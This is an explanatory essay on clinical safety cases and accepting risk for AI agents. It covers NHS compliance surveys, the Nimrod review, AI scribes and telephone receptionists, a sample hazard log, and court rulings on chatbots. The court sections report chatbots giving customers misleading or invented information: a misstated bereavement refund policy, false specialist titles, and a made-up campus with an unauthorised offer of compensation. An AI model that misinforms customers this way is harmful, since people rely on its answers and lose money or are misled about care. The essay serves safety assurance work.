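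The median organisation had both reports for 25.6 per cent of its technologies, compared with 17.3 per cent when all organisations' technologies are pooled. Organisations with many technologies lower the pooled figure. For example, if one trust has both reports for 5 of its 10 systems and another has both for 50 of its 500, the average of the two trusts' rates is 30 per cent, but only 11 per cent of their combined systems have both.

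A long list of technologies may also be a sign of diligence. One organisation told the researchers that the standards covered only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient records). A trust that counts this way needs only five pairs of reports for a perfect score, while one that also counts every app and booking tool will look negligent. Trusts reported between 3 and 1,115 technologies, and differences in size are unlikely to explain the whole range. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, and the longest list among them had 50 technologies. Sixteen reported having no assessments at all.

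Oskrochi and colleagues calculate that 78 per cent of the technologies had no deployer's safety case. This figure matters more for sign-off, because a hospital would use the deployer's safety case to record who accepted the residual risk and why. The survey doesn't separate AI from other software, so nobody can tell from it whether hospitals treat agents more carefully than other software.

### Why the records are missing

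Some organisations explained their answers in the free-text boxes. One said it didn't ask for the supplier's report when buying because suppliers should provide it by default, but it kept no record of whether they had. Another had started its clinical safety process in 2022 and applied it only to new systems and upgrades. A third reviewed its older systems only after a serious incident.

*Unfit for the future?*, a follow-up paper by the same researchers, returns to these comments and adds unpublished data on clinical safety officers' hours. BMJ Group, which published the paper in August 2026, reports an average of about one full-time officer per organisation, with 1.3 at trusts and 0.4 at integrated care boards. Trusts in the original survey used an average of 107 technologies, so very roughly, a full-time officer there covers about 80 and has under three working days a year for each. The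 organisations' comments suggest that even these hours are overstated, because most officers do the work alongside another job.

Eleven organisations had made the role part of a senior leader's job, such as associate medical director or chief clinical information officer. The researchers object that these people have the least time for it. The same person could also end up approving the record and accepting the risk. This would happen if a trust gave the role to its chief clinical information officer and, like TEWV, made that officer one of the two people who accept the risk.

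The follow-up names four causes of non-compliance, which are poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and oversight, ineffective assurance processes, and the view that the safety officer's job can be added to an existing post. The researchers argue, plausibly, that the four reinforce one another. An officer with half a day a week won't build a register of systems, and without a register nobody notices how much of the officer's work is left undone. Patient Safety Learning's *Digital clinical safety in the UK, an open and informed position* (2025) reports that clinical safety officers had made similar complaints about capacity in a 2024 survey. But the evidence for the four causes is comments typed into a form, and the researchers concede that interviews would have given them more depth. The comments can't show which cause matters most, or whether paying for more officers would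 fix the other three.

### Whether a missing record means danger

Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, disputes how people have interpreted the headline figures, arguing that a missing document doesn't prove a system is unsafe. The supplier may have written a good report that the hospital never requested or has since lost. Staff may also have used an old system for so long that they know its risks and work around them, so writing a safety case now would add little beyond paperwork. Pavard also points out that nobody has published evidence that having more safety officers improves patient outcomes, and that assessments take those officers' time away from patient care.

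Both sides have commercial interests, so their arguments should be judged on their merits. Pavard writes for a consultancy that offers compliance services, and two of the survey's four researchers have businesses that provide clinical safety services.

Pavard has the better case on the scope of the standards. Oskrochi and colleagues maintain that the definitions are clear, but they also report that later official guidance restricted the standards to technologies used in "real-time or near-real-time direct care", a condition that isn't in the original specification. Hospitals that read different documents could arrive at different lists in good faith.

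A weaker argument, made by a council of clinical safety officers in 2024, is that systems which have run for years without trouble probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with examples of faults that people missed or failed to act on for years. Incompatible systems in the national breast screening programme affected 122,000 women over nine years. Errors in the way one product fed patients' records into QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk, affected at least 260,000 people over seven years. They also cite Horizon, the Post Office accounting system whose bugs, compounded by the organisation's culture, led to the conviction of more than 700 subpostmasters. Because the subpostmasters weren't patients, a hazard log limited to clinical harm would not have covered the harm to them.

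These examples show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of safety when the people harmed can't see the cause. A woman who never receives a screening invitation has no particular reason to suspect the software. None of the examples proves that a safety case would have found the fault.

The argument from long use hardly applies to a new AI agent, because nobody has years of experience with it. If the eye clinic has no record from launch day, it also has nothing to compare a replacement model with.

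The survey counted reports but did not assess their quality. The current standards don't define a good safety case or provide a way to audit one, and Oskrochi and colleagues describe organisations that fill in a template with minimal changes, adopt another hospital's safety case without adapting it, or leave their own untouched after the system has changed. All of these would have counted as compliant in the survey. The training that qualifies a clinician as a safety officer typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it self-led online. *What good looks like in clinical safety*, a later paper by two of the researchers (Oskrochi and Grimes, 2026), provides a tool for assessing the quality of safety cases written under the two standards. A hospital could use such a tool to judge a supplier's report before relying on it, if someone has time to read the report.

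### The review of the standards

NHS England had begun reviewing both standards before the survey's results came out. Between January and July 2025, it held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other specialists. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory, and they concluded that no other existing standard could replace them. They also supported tiers like those for medical devices, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. Every group found important gaps, including the governance of AI, complex interactions between systems, and modern software development, in which suppliers continuously release small changes. The groups consistently said the current means of securing compliance were insufficient, and asked for better tracking, clearer consequences and closer links with inspection.

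NHS England then ran a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026, aimed mainly at people who already work with the standards. It promised a report on the responses and a proposed approach to revision, but these had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

NHS England describes the standards as having created a mature system with thousands of trained officers. That is hard to reconcile with 17 per cent full assurance, although trained officers may not have been given hours to do the work. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026), the chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues that the standards are the right instrument but that organisations have reduced them to documents they complete to satisfy procurement. Flashman would involve patients in the process, feed digital safety incidents into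 the NHS's national system for learning from patient safety events, and give safety officers time, authority and protection.

The NHS survey paper recommends outside enforcement and suggests giving the role to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England. Enforcement would produce more safety cases, but they could still be misleading, as the Nimrod's was.

### The Nimrod safety case

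On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 suffered a catastrophic fire on a mission over Afghanistan, just after refuelling in mid-air (Haddon-Cave, speaking at the *Piper 25* oil and gas conference). The government commissioned Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

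The Nimrods had been flying for about thirty years before anyone wrote a safety case for them. BAE Systems drew it up with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* dates the work to between 2001 and 2005 and puts the cost at £400,000. The arrangement seemed respectable, since the contractor knew the aircraft, the customer would answer for the result, and an outside firm was there to check it.

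BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The two groups overlapped, so the percentages cannot be added together. Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving a duct that carried hot air through the aircraft, was in both groups, and BAE Systems had not assessed it properly. Yet at handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task and that they could sign it off.

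In November of that year, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake-up call". The rupture was a chance to go back to H73 and check what had been done about it.

Somebody had identified the fire hazard, numbered it in the hazard log, and correctly marked the work on it as incomplete. The failure came later, when people treated the safety case as complete even though the log was full of open entries.

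The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* says that a wing commander, who later became an air commodore, signed the safety case without checking it carefully. This seems to be George Baber, the project team's leader, though Haddon-Cave's review gives his rank at the time as group captain. Haddon-Cave also criticised Wing Commander Michael Eagles, of the same team, for personal failures over the safety case.

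### Faults that a signature cannot cure

A more careful signatory would have caught some of this by asking what share of the hazards were still open. That takes a minute, and an answer of 40 per cent is a reason to refuse to sign. A company about to launch an AI agent can easily adopt the same check. The operations director at the opticians could insist on seeing the number of open and unrated hazards, with a one-sentence description of each of the worst, before looking at any argument that the agent is safe.

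Refusing to sign would not have made the aircraft safe. Someone still had to do the engineering work on H73, and a refusal would have sent it back to the contractor that had skipped it. The operators who flew and maintained the aircraft had contributed too little. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the lack of operator input among the shortcomings of military safety cases, along with routine outsourcing, obscure language, audits that checked only the process, failure to account for an aircraft's age, and the assumption, made in advance, that the aircraft was safe. People who start from that assumption tend to treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. The argument for leaving old NHS systems alone depends on much the same assumption, which was false for the Nimrod even after thirty years of flying.

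Requiring a signature also could not remove the pressures on the person signing. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the thirteenth chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, traces them to a defence review in 1998. The organisation that supported the aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, while wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demand for flying. The ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits, and removed a tier of senior officers from the chain of delegated responsibility for airworthiness. Baber, whose job others described as "awesome" in scope, told the review he felt "abandoned" when that tier disappeared. One former senior officer recalled that being on top of airworthiness had once been the way to get ahead, but by 2004 it was being on top of the budget.

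In July 1998 a team of reviewers inside the RAF warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people and fewer serviceable aircraft. At a meeting that September the warning was dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Ten years later, Haddon-Cave found many of the same concerns among ordinary staff at the Nimrods' base.

Haddon-Cave judged that all this partly explained the two officers' failures but did not excuse them. The review also held two successive chiefs of defence logistics particularly responsible for the cuts and their consequences. This division of blame seems right, because having a named signatory can make it easy to overlook the people who set the signatory's budget and targets. If the opticians' chief executive tells the operations director to halve the cost of the call centre by Christmas, the director's decision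 to sign the agent's safety case will depend more on that target than on whether the agent is safe.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, was in the meetings and came away with the same false impression as the customer. An adviser who sees only the contractor's presentation isn't much of a check on the contractor. An independent reviewer of an AI agent needs access to the test results and the hazard log, and ideally to the agent itself, so that they can try the conversations that worry them most.

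Several of the remedies went beyond the document. By December 2009 the government had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave particularly welcomed an independent new military airworthiness authority led by a senior officer, a new structure of duty holders, and new approaches to accident investigation and safety cases. Military aviation still uses duty holders. They address a weakness evident in the Nimrod case, where responsibility lay with a project team that was busy saving money and had little supervision.

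Haddon-Cave wanted to rename the safety case a "Risk Case", so that authors would set out to describe what could go wrong. The name didn't catch on, and the ministry's guidance still uses "safety case". The review also proposed six principles, which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists: the document should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". "Home-grown" is probably the hardest for an organisation buying an AI agent to meet, because the supplier or a consultant will usually offer to write everything.

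### The paperwork objection

Haddon-Cave called the military's habit "paper safety", and many people who have had to write a safety case will recognise it. The objection to safety cases is that the method itself encourages this habit. An organisation pays someone to show that a system is safe, usually after buying it, and that person looks for supporting evidence and finds some. The resulting document can be worse than none, because it reassures people who would otherwise have stayed worried.

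A short safety document can also mislead. The *London Review of Books* article compares the Nimrod with a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of illness. The butcher's written food safety plan cited quality awards that didn't exist and gave physically impossible cooling times for meat. It left out bought-in products, and mishandling of those products caused the outbreak. The article adds that the inspectors missed all of these deficiencies. A cook with a thermometer could have disproved the cooling times in an afternoon. The equivalent check for an agent is to rerun a few of the tests in the hazard log and see whether the results match.

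The best reply to the objection comes from a programme in which NHS teams wrote safety cases for their own clinical services. THIS Institute's *What can safety cases offer for patient safety* evaluated the programme by examining 13 safety cases and conducting 143 interviews with project teams and senior leaders. Both groups valued having the hazards in a single document. The work sometimes uncovered hazards that nobody had known about, and clinical teams found some problems they could fix themselves. But the teams often struggled with risk analysis techniques. These findings are evidence that writing a safety case can teach an organisation about its hazards, but they don't show that fewer patients came to harm. The teams were also taking part in a special programme, so the findings may not apply to a safety officer with eighty systems to cover and a launch date to meet.

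*Should healthcare providers do safety cases*, a review of practice in six British industries, argues that healthcare may benefit more from using safety cases to describe risk than from using them to show regulators that the risk is acceptable. An author who only has to describe the risk has less reason to hide an open hazard. But somebody must still decide whether to launch after the risk has been described.

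An organisation can keep the safety case separate from the decision to accept the risk. At the opticians, the safety case would contain no recommendation to launch. The operations director would then accept or refuse the risk on a separate page, giving reasons that refer to particular hazards. The director could still sign without reading the safety case, as happened with the Nimrod, but would find it harder to write the reasons without reading it.

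## AI scribes and AI receptionists in the NHS

NHS England expects a clinical safety assessment for two kinds of language-model product that suppliers now offer the NHS: AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes, and AI receptionists, which answer a surgery's telephone. Both look like office software, and a buyer who sees them that way is unlikely to record reasons for accepting a clinical risk. Many of the buyers are GP practices, which are mostly small businesses owned by some of their doctors, the partners. A practice manager could easily choose either product on price.

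### What a scribe can get wrong

An AI scribe records and transcribes the conversation, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a summary, a letter or a list of clinical codes. NHS England first issued guidance on scribes in April 2025. HTN's *Ambient voice technology guidance launched by NHSE to support adoption* (2025) reports that NHS England asked organisations to assign a clinical safety officer, identify the key risks, complete the deployer's documents under DCB0160 and assess data protection. Those duties remain in the July 2026 version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*.

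The clinical hazards in the guidance are missing information, incorrect information or context, and late notes. One example is a scribe that mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. If a patient says, "My sister thinks it's angina, but surely that would hurt more," the summary might read "angina", and the next doctor to open the record could treat a disease the patient doesn't have. Omissions are harder to spot because a summary with a missing allergy still reads well. Scribes may also do worse with some regional accents, speech disorders and people who speak English as a second language, so errors could repeatedly affect the same patients.

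Other hazards come from how people use the software. If the scribe isn't connected to the patient record, the clinician has to copy and paste the note, and can put it in the wrong patient's file. A clinician can also type an instruction that takes the scribe beyond its intended purpose. For example, a clinician who asks what the consultation missed may get a suggested diagnosis, a function that nobody at the practice has assessed.

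The main control is that the clinician reviews and approves every output before anyone acts on it. NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among the risks, and it weakens this control. Suppose six GPs each see 25 patients a day, and one draft note in 100 contains an error that could change someone's treatment, which makes seven or eight such errors a week. If the GPs catch 90 per cent of them, fewer than one a week gets into the records. If the software's error rate stays the same but three months of good drafts have made the GPs less careful, and they catch 60 per cent, three a week get in.

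A hazard log that lists "clinician review" as a control therefore needs evidence of how well clinicians catch errors. A practice could gather some by running simulated consultations, planting errors in the draft notes and counting how many the GPs notice. NHS England asks for regular audits of the notes, and wants deployers to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It has been slower to publish template hazard logs and safety cases, which the July 2026 version of its guidance still lists as due in "early 2026".

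### The 2025 warning and the 2026 change

By June 2025 many clinicians were using scribes that didn't meet the guidance. On 9 June Alec Price-Forbes, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer, sent out a warning that described wide use through "free trials or through direct commissioning", according to The Medical Republic's *NHS drops 'medical device' bomb on AI scribes in UK*. Free trials are a particular problem for safety because they skip the purchase, when somebody would normally ask for the supplier's safety case. NHS bodies had to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with suppliers that did not comply, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects*. Digital Health's *BMA warns GPs on the 'substantial' risks of AI scribing tools* (2025) reports that the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, then advised GPs to pause using scribes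 unless they had carried out safety and data protection checks.

The warning also set minimum requirements, which Essex LMC, a local medical committee representing GPs, summarises for them in *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026). A scribe that summarised medical information had to be a class 1 medical device. One that produced diagnoses, management plans, referrals or calculations had to be at least class 2a, which requires certification by an approved outside body.

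NHS England still allows pilots of up to four months, but the supplier must meet every requirement during the pilot. In January 2026 it opened a registry of scribe suppliers. The suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete. A practice can use the registry to find a supplier's evidence, but an entry doesn't mean anyone has judged the product safe for that practice.

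The rule on summaries changed on 29 July 2026. The MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, explains in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) that a scribe is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. This excludes software that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to review. An agent that saves its transcript without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them is a medical device.

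The manufacturer's instructions and advertising help determine the intended purpose. The MHRA gives the example of two scribes with identical functions, one of which is a medical device because its maker claims it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't stop a product from being a medical device if it offers diagnoses.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a scribe which chooses what goes into a summary is already making judgements that can influence a diagnosis. The college expects that clinicians and trusts will bear more of the responsibility for errors. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates are also dismayed, and argue that doctors are not trained to assess the accuracy of such products.

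The college is right that the hazard doesn't depend on the advertising, since a missing allergy is equally dangerous in both of MHRA's identical scribes. The NHS safety standards partly close the gap because they apply whether or not a product is a device. But device manufacturers also have a legal duty to monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to MHRA, which the maker of a simple scribe no longer has. A deployer that wants the same information now has to get it through the contract. In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and MHRA tell boards to secure contractual rights to audit compliance and manage changes, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

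The same letter predicts that scribes will start to order medicines and tests. A software update could therefore turn a scribe that a practice already uses into an agent and a medical device. Boards need a process for noticing such updates.

### Who is liable when the note is wrong

NHS England describes liability for AI products as "largely uncharted", with little case law, but its guidance and the committees' summaries give a fairly clear picture of who could be held liable. Wessex LMCs' *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) attributes the final note, legally and clinically, to the practitioner who signs it off. According to the June 2025 warning, liability for using a non-compliant product falls on the organisation that deployed it or the individual user.

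Choosing a compliant product doesn't move the liability to the supplier. A trust or GP practice has a non-delegable duty of care, meaning it still owes that duty to the patient when it uses someone else's product. If nobody can establish which party was at fault, or the supplier has too little cover to pay, the claim may fall on the trust or practice. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, which is much easier if the contract sets out each party's responsibilities. NHS England also wants contracts to cover local customisation, such as a practice's own note templates.

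Suppose an AI scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy, a GP approves the note without noticing, and a colleague prescribes penicillin the following month. The patient can claim against the practice whether or not its partners accepted the risk. Refusing to sign the safety case would protect the partners only if they also stopped using the scribe.

Sign-off is a further problem in small practices, where one partner could be the scribe's keenest user, the clinical safety officer and one of the people accepting the risk. SSLMCs, another group of local medical committees, considers it unrealistic for every practice to appoint its own safety officer. It wants integrated care boards to fund and train a GP to do the job for several practices. This would help with the shortage of safety officers and mean that the person approving the hazard log didn't own the business.

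### Why answering the telephone is clinical work

An AI receptionist takes calls that the practice diverts to it, and can answer many at once. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions*, advice that reached practices in 2026, leaves the decision to buy one to the practice. Much of the advice concerns the GP contract, which requires practices to buy phone systems from approved suppliers and report eight measures of their calls. Most AI receptionists come from other suppliers, so the practice and its phone company may no longer know the total number of calls. Without that count, the practice also can't tell how many patients hung up on the agent.

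NHS England calls clinical safety assurance "imperative" and names DCB0129 as the standard the product must meet. A GP commenting on Pulse's *GPs told to ensure they are not breaching contract* pointed out that DCB0129 is for suppliers and that practices have to meet DCB0160. The commenter is right, and the slip matters because a practice that relied on the advice alone might check the supplier's file but never assess the risks of using the product with its own patients, staff and appointment system.

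The advice also tells practices to agree what happens when the system fails, and gives 99.9 per cent availability during surgery hours as an example of a service standard. GP practices are open for about 2,650 core hours a year, so a supplier could meet that standard with an outage of more than two and a half hours. An outage at eight on a Monday morning would fall in the busiest part of the week. Practices should also keep other routes open for patients who struggle with automated systems, including people with disabilities or limited English.

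A booking can harm a patient because it determines how long an illness goes unexamined, though the advice doesn't explain this. Callers rarely separate their clinical problem from their administrative request. Someone who is breathless may ask for "something next week" to avoid making a fuss, and a good receptionist notices that the caller is breathless and finds a doctor. An agent sold only to book appointments would probably not be a medical device, because the MHRA considers a product's intended purpose. The NHS standards still cover it because they are based on what can happen to the patient.

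### How conversational agents fail

A practice needs some idea of where a telephone agent can go wrong before it can list the causes of a dangerous booking. Aftab (2025), in the University of York doctoral thesis *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, sets out a five-phase method for this. The analyst classifies the ways the agent can fail, identifies and rates the resulting hazards, derives safety requirements, builds a safety case as a diagram of claims and evidence, and then tests the result with experiments and interviews.

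Aftab sorts the failures and their causes into four categories: software, hardware, user and environment. In software failures, an agent may mishear the words, misunderstand them, choose the wrong action or word its answer badly. The thesis illustrates misunderstanding with an example from earlier research, in which a user says that her husband is losing consciousness. The agent hears her correctly but asks for his name and looks up his contact details.

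The analyst looks for hazards by following each piece of information through the system and applying the guidewords "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "incorrect value". If a caller reports chest pain, "omission" might mean that the symptom never reaches the booking decision, and "incorrect value" might mean that the agent records a chest infection instead.

Aftab first tried the method on a purpose-built symptom checker that asked about abdominal pain, flashing lights and floaters in the eye. When a user typed "1" for abdominal pain, the checker started asking about flashing lights. Another user finished one questionnaire and said, "Now I want to check flashing lights." The checker recorded flashing lights as a confirmed symptom without asking any questions. These errors are unsurprising, since the checker had only 15 to 20 training examples for each type of request. The more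 useful finding is that many correct interpretations had confidence scores below 0.7 and several wrong ones scored above 0.5. A rule that passed low-scoring conversations to a person would therefore have missed some errors and interrupted many good conversations.

Aftab's main case study was Hinata, a pseudonym for an agent that several NHS trusts use to telephone patients after cataract surgery. It asks about five symptoms, including severe pain and new floaters, and decides whether the patient needs a clinical review. A clinician checks calls that do not go as expected. People who list a nurse's check as a control often forget to consider how the nurse might fail. The analysis found important failures that began with the clinician checking Hinata's calls, so Aftab added human reviewers to the classification.

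Aftab concludes that the method helps identify failures that depend on context and trace each requirement back to a hazard. The evaluation of the Hinata work is based on interviews with three people, one of whom had helped design the system, so it is evidence that the method is usable but not that it prevents harm. The method was also built for agents with separate components for hearing, understanding and deciding. Aftab doesn't claim that it works for large language models, which may do several of these jobs at once. A practice can still check what a language-model agent heard, recorded and did. The thesis doesn't cover formal acceptance of the residual risk, so a practice has to add that step itself.

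### A caller with chest pain

Suppose a practice with three surgeries and 30,000 patients wants an AI receptionist to take its 3,000 calls a week. About 600 callers a year have chest pain, and one in 50 of those, or 12 a year, is having a heart attack or a similar emergency. These figures are invented. The ratings use the NHS matrix, with likelihood counted per year.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference | R-03 |
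| Hazard | The agent books a routine appointment for a caller with chest pain |
| Causes | The agent hears "chest" as "test" and offers a blood test; it treats "a routine appointment" as the whole request; it loses track of the symptom while searching for a date; the caller describes the pain as indigestion; the caller is on a noisy bus |
| Harm | A patient having a heart attack waits for the appointment and dies |
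| Initial rating | Severity major; likelihood high; score 4 |
| Controls | (a) The booking software refuses any appointment until the agent has asked about chest pain and trouble breathing and recorded a "no". Any other answer sends the call to staff. (b) Separate software searches the transcript for 80 phrases, such as "tight chest", and transfers the call. (c) Every transferred caller first hears a message to ring 999 if they may be having a heart attack. Owner of all three: practice manager |
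| Test evidence | 240 scripted calls, five runs each, in local accents and with background noise. Without controls, the agent booked a routine appointment in 96 of 1,200 runs. With (a) and (b), it did so in 6. Control (c): the message played in all 50 test transfers |
| Residual rating | Severity major; likelihood low; score 3 |
| Record approved by | Clinical safety officer, a GP shared with neighbouring practices |
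| Residual risk accepted by | The partners; the senior partner signs for them |
| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model, or staff take longer than a minute to answer transferred calls |

Without controls, the agent mishandled 8 per cent of the test calls, which would mean about one mishandled emergency a year. With the controls it mishandled 0.5 per cent, or one emergency in about 17 years. These figures overstate the harm, because not every such patient would die. The 0.5 per cent figure is based on only six failures, so the true rate could be as high as 1.1 per cent, or one emergency in eight years. If all six came from two scripts in which the caller blamed indigestion and answered "no" to the question about chest pain, the practice would know which callers its controls miss, but not how many of its real patients describe their symptoms that way.

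A score of 3 is acceptable only if the partners can show that reducing the risk further is impractical. The obvious way to reduce it is to have staff take every call that mentions a symptom. Before rejecting this option, the partners should test their human receptionists with the same scripts to see whether they also book an appointment for the caller with indigestion. They should also consider how long callers queue. If patients now wait 20 minutes at eight in the morning, an agent that answers immediately and tells them to ring 999 when necessary has a clinical benefit to weigh against its errors.

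The phrase list in control (b) also needs care. *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), an expert consensus on agents that talk to patients, calls for escalation triggers that testers have deliberately tried to defeat, and for a balance between catching every emergency and raising false alarms. Suppose the 80 phrases send 60 calls a week to staff, 12 of them from people with chest pain. Adding every word for pain might raise that to 600 calls a week and catch a few more emergencies. But receptionists would then have 120 transfers a day, nearly all for harmless complaints, and a caller having a heart attack would wait longer to reach them.

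### Accepting the risk in stages

The partners can accept the risk in stages rather than all on the first day. For example, an online skin clinic might want an AI to issue new acne prescriptions without an appointment. For the first 50 patients, a physician could approve each prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician could review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that check only a weekly sample.

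Each stage accepts a different risk. In the first, a bad prescription reaches a patient only if the AI and the physician both get it wrong. In the second, the patient may already be using the treatment when the physician finds the mistake. In the third, the physician may never see it. The clinic can limit the harm by letting the AI choose only from a short list of topical treatments, where finding a mistake late is usually tolerable. But if the list includes retinoid creams, for example, the AI still has to find out whether the patient is pregnant, because doctors avoid prescribing them in pregnancy.

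The evidence at each step is fairly thin. If the first 50 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. After 500 with no serious error, it could still be 0.6 per cent. The thresholds are also only patient counts, so reaching the 50th patient doesn't show that the AI did well with the first 49. The clinic should therefore add a pass mark, such as a maximum number of prescriptions that the physician had to change, and name the person who decides whether to move on. It should also say what would send the AI back to an earlier stage.

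Staging works best for errors that are common enough to show up early. The practice's AI receptionist would take its 500th call on the first day, and there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one of those 500 callers would be having a heart attack. Staff who listened in on those calls would learn whether the agent can cope with accents and cancellations, but for R-03 the partners would still have to rely on the scripted calls.

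## Customer service: an airline agent that answers questions and issues refunds

A customer service agent's mistakes usually cost somebody money. In the best-known legal case, a Canadian tribunal ordered an airline to pay C$812.02 because its website's chatbot had misdescribed a refund policy. The NHS standards do not count financial loss as harm, so a team following them would have had nowhere to record this hazard. An airline can still follow the same steps, from defining the intended use to having a named person accept the residual risk, but it first has to write its own definition of harm.

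### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt, the customer in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. According to its answer, a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets between Vancouver and Toronto at full price and applied for the refund within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims made after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page where Air Canada published that policy.

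In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference. It offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt declined.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never produced them.

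Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, and a customer who reasonably relied on it and lost money. Because carelessness is part of the test, a hazard log with tests of the bereavement question would have given Air Canada some evidence of care. The airline might still have lost, since anyone who compared the chatbot's answer with the linked page would have found the error. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the chatbot may have followed a script, with no AI involved.

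The damages were C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees made up the rest of the award. The tribunal made two addition errors of C$10 each, and by its own method the damages should have been C$670.88. People get refunds wrong too, which is another reason to give human staff the same test questions as the agent.

The ruling has limited reach because it is a small-claims decision. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha note in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that it doesn't bind South African courts and that no reported case there has tested the point, but they think those courts may well adopt similar reasoning.

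### Later rulings and invented policies

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026 and gave much fuller reasons. Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. When someone asked whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. They were not, and the chatbot also gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company and has published the judgment.

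Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had trained it only on the company's own accurate material, and that consumers know AI makes mistakes. The court rejected all three arguments. After the association complained, the company had instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and had added a filter that removed the word from answers. The court treated this easy fix as proof that the company controlled the chatbot. It said the company could reasonably have done so before launch, because patients were so likely to ask such a question. It also thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted them. The court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a leading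 question.

An airline that adds a cheap control the day after a complaint may therefore have trouble explaining why it didn't add it earlier. The bereavement question belongs in the log before launch, along with any other question new staff would hear in their first week.

However, good records may not prevent an order like the German one. The court ruled against Aesthetify mainly because it treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, whether or not the company had been careless. It ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

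DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may point towards strict liability in practice for what a chatbot tells customers on the company's own website. The law firm found no similar decision in the United States. A California statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026, on different facts. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang proved it wrong, the chatbot offered to pay compensation and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which Liang did. Sixth Tone reports that the court dismissed the claim because an AI cannot make a binding promise and the developer had not authorised the chatbot to speak on its behalf. Gowling WLG describes the Chinese approach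 as fault-based, with some tolerance for inaccuracy. An airline could not easily rely on this ruling, because it authorises its agent to tell customers what they are owed and sometimes to pay them.

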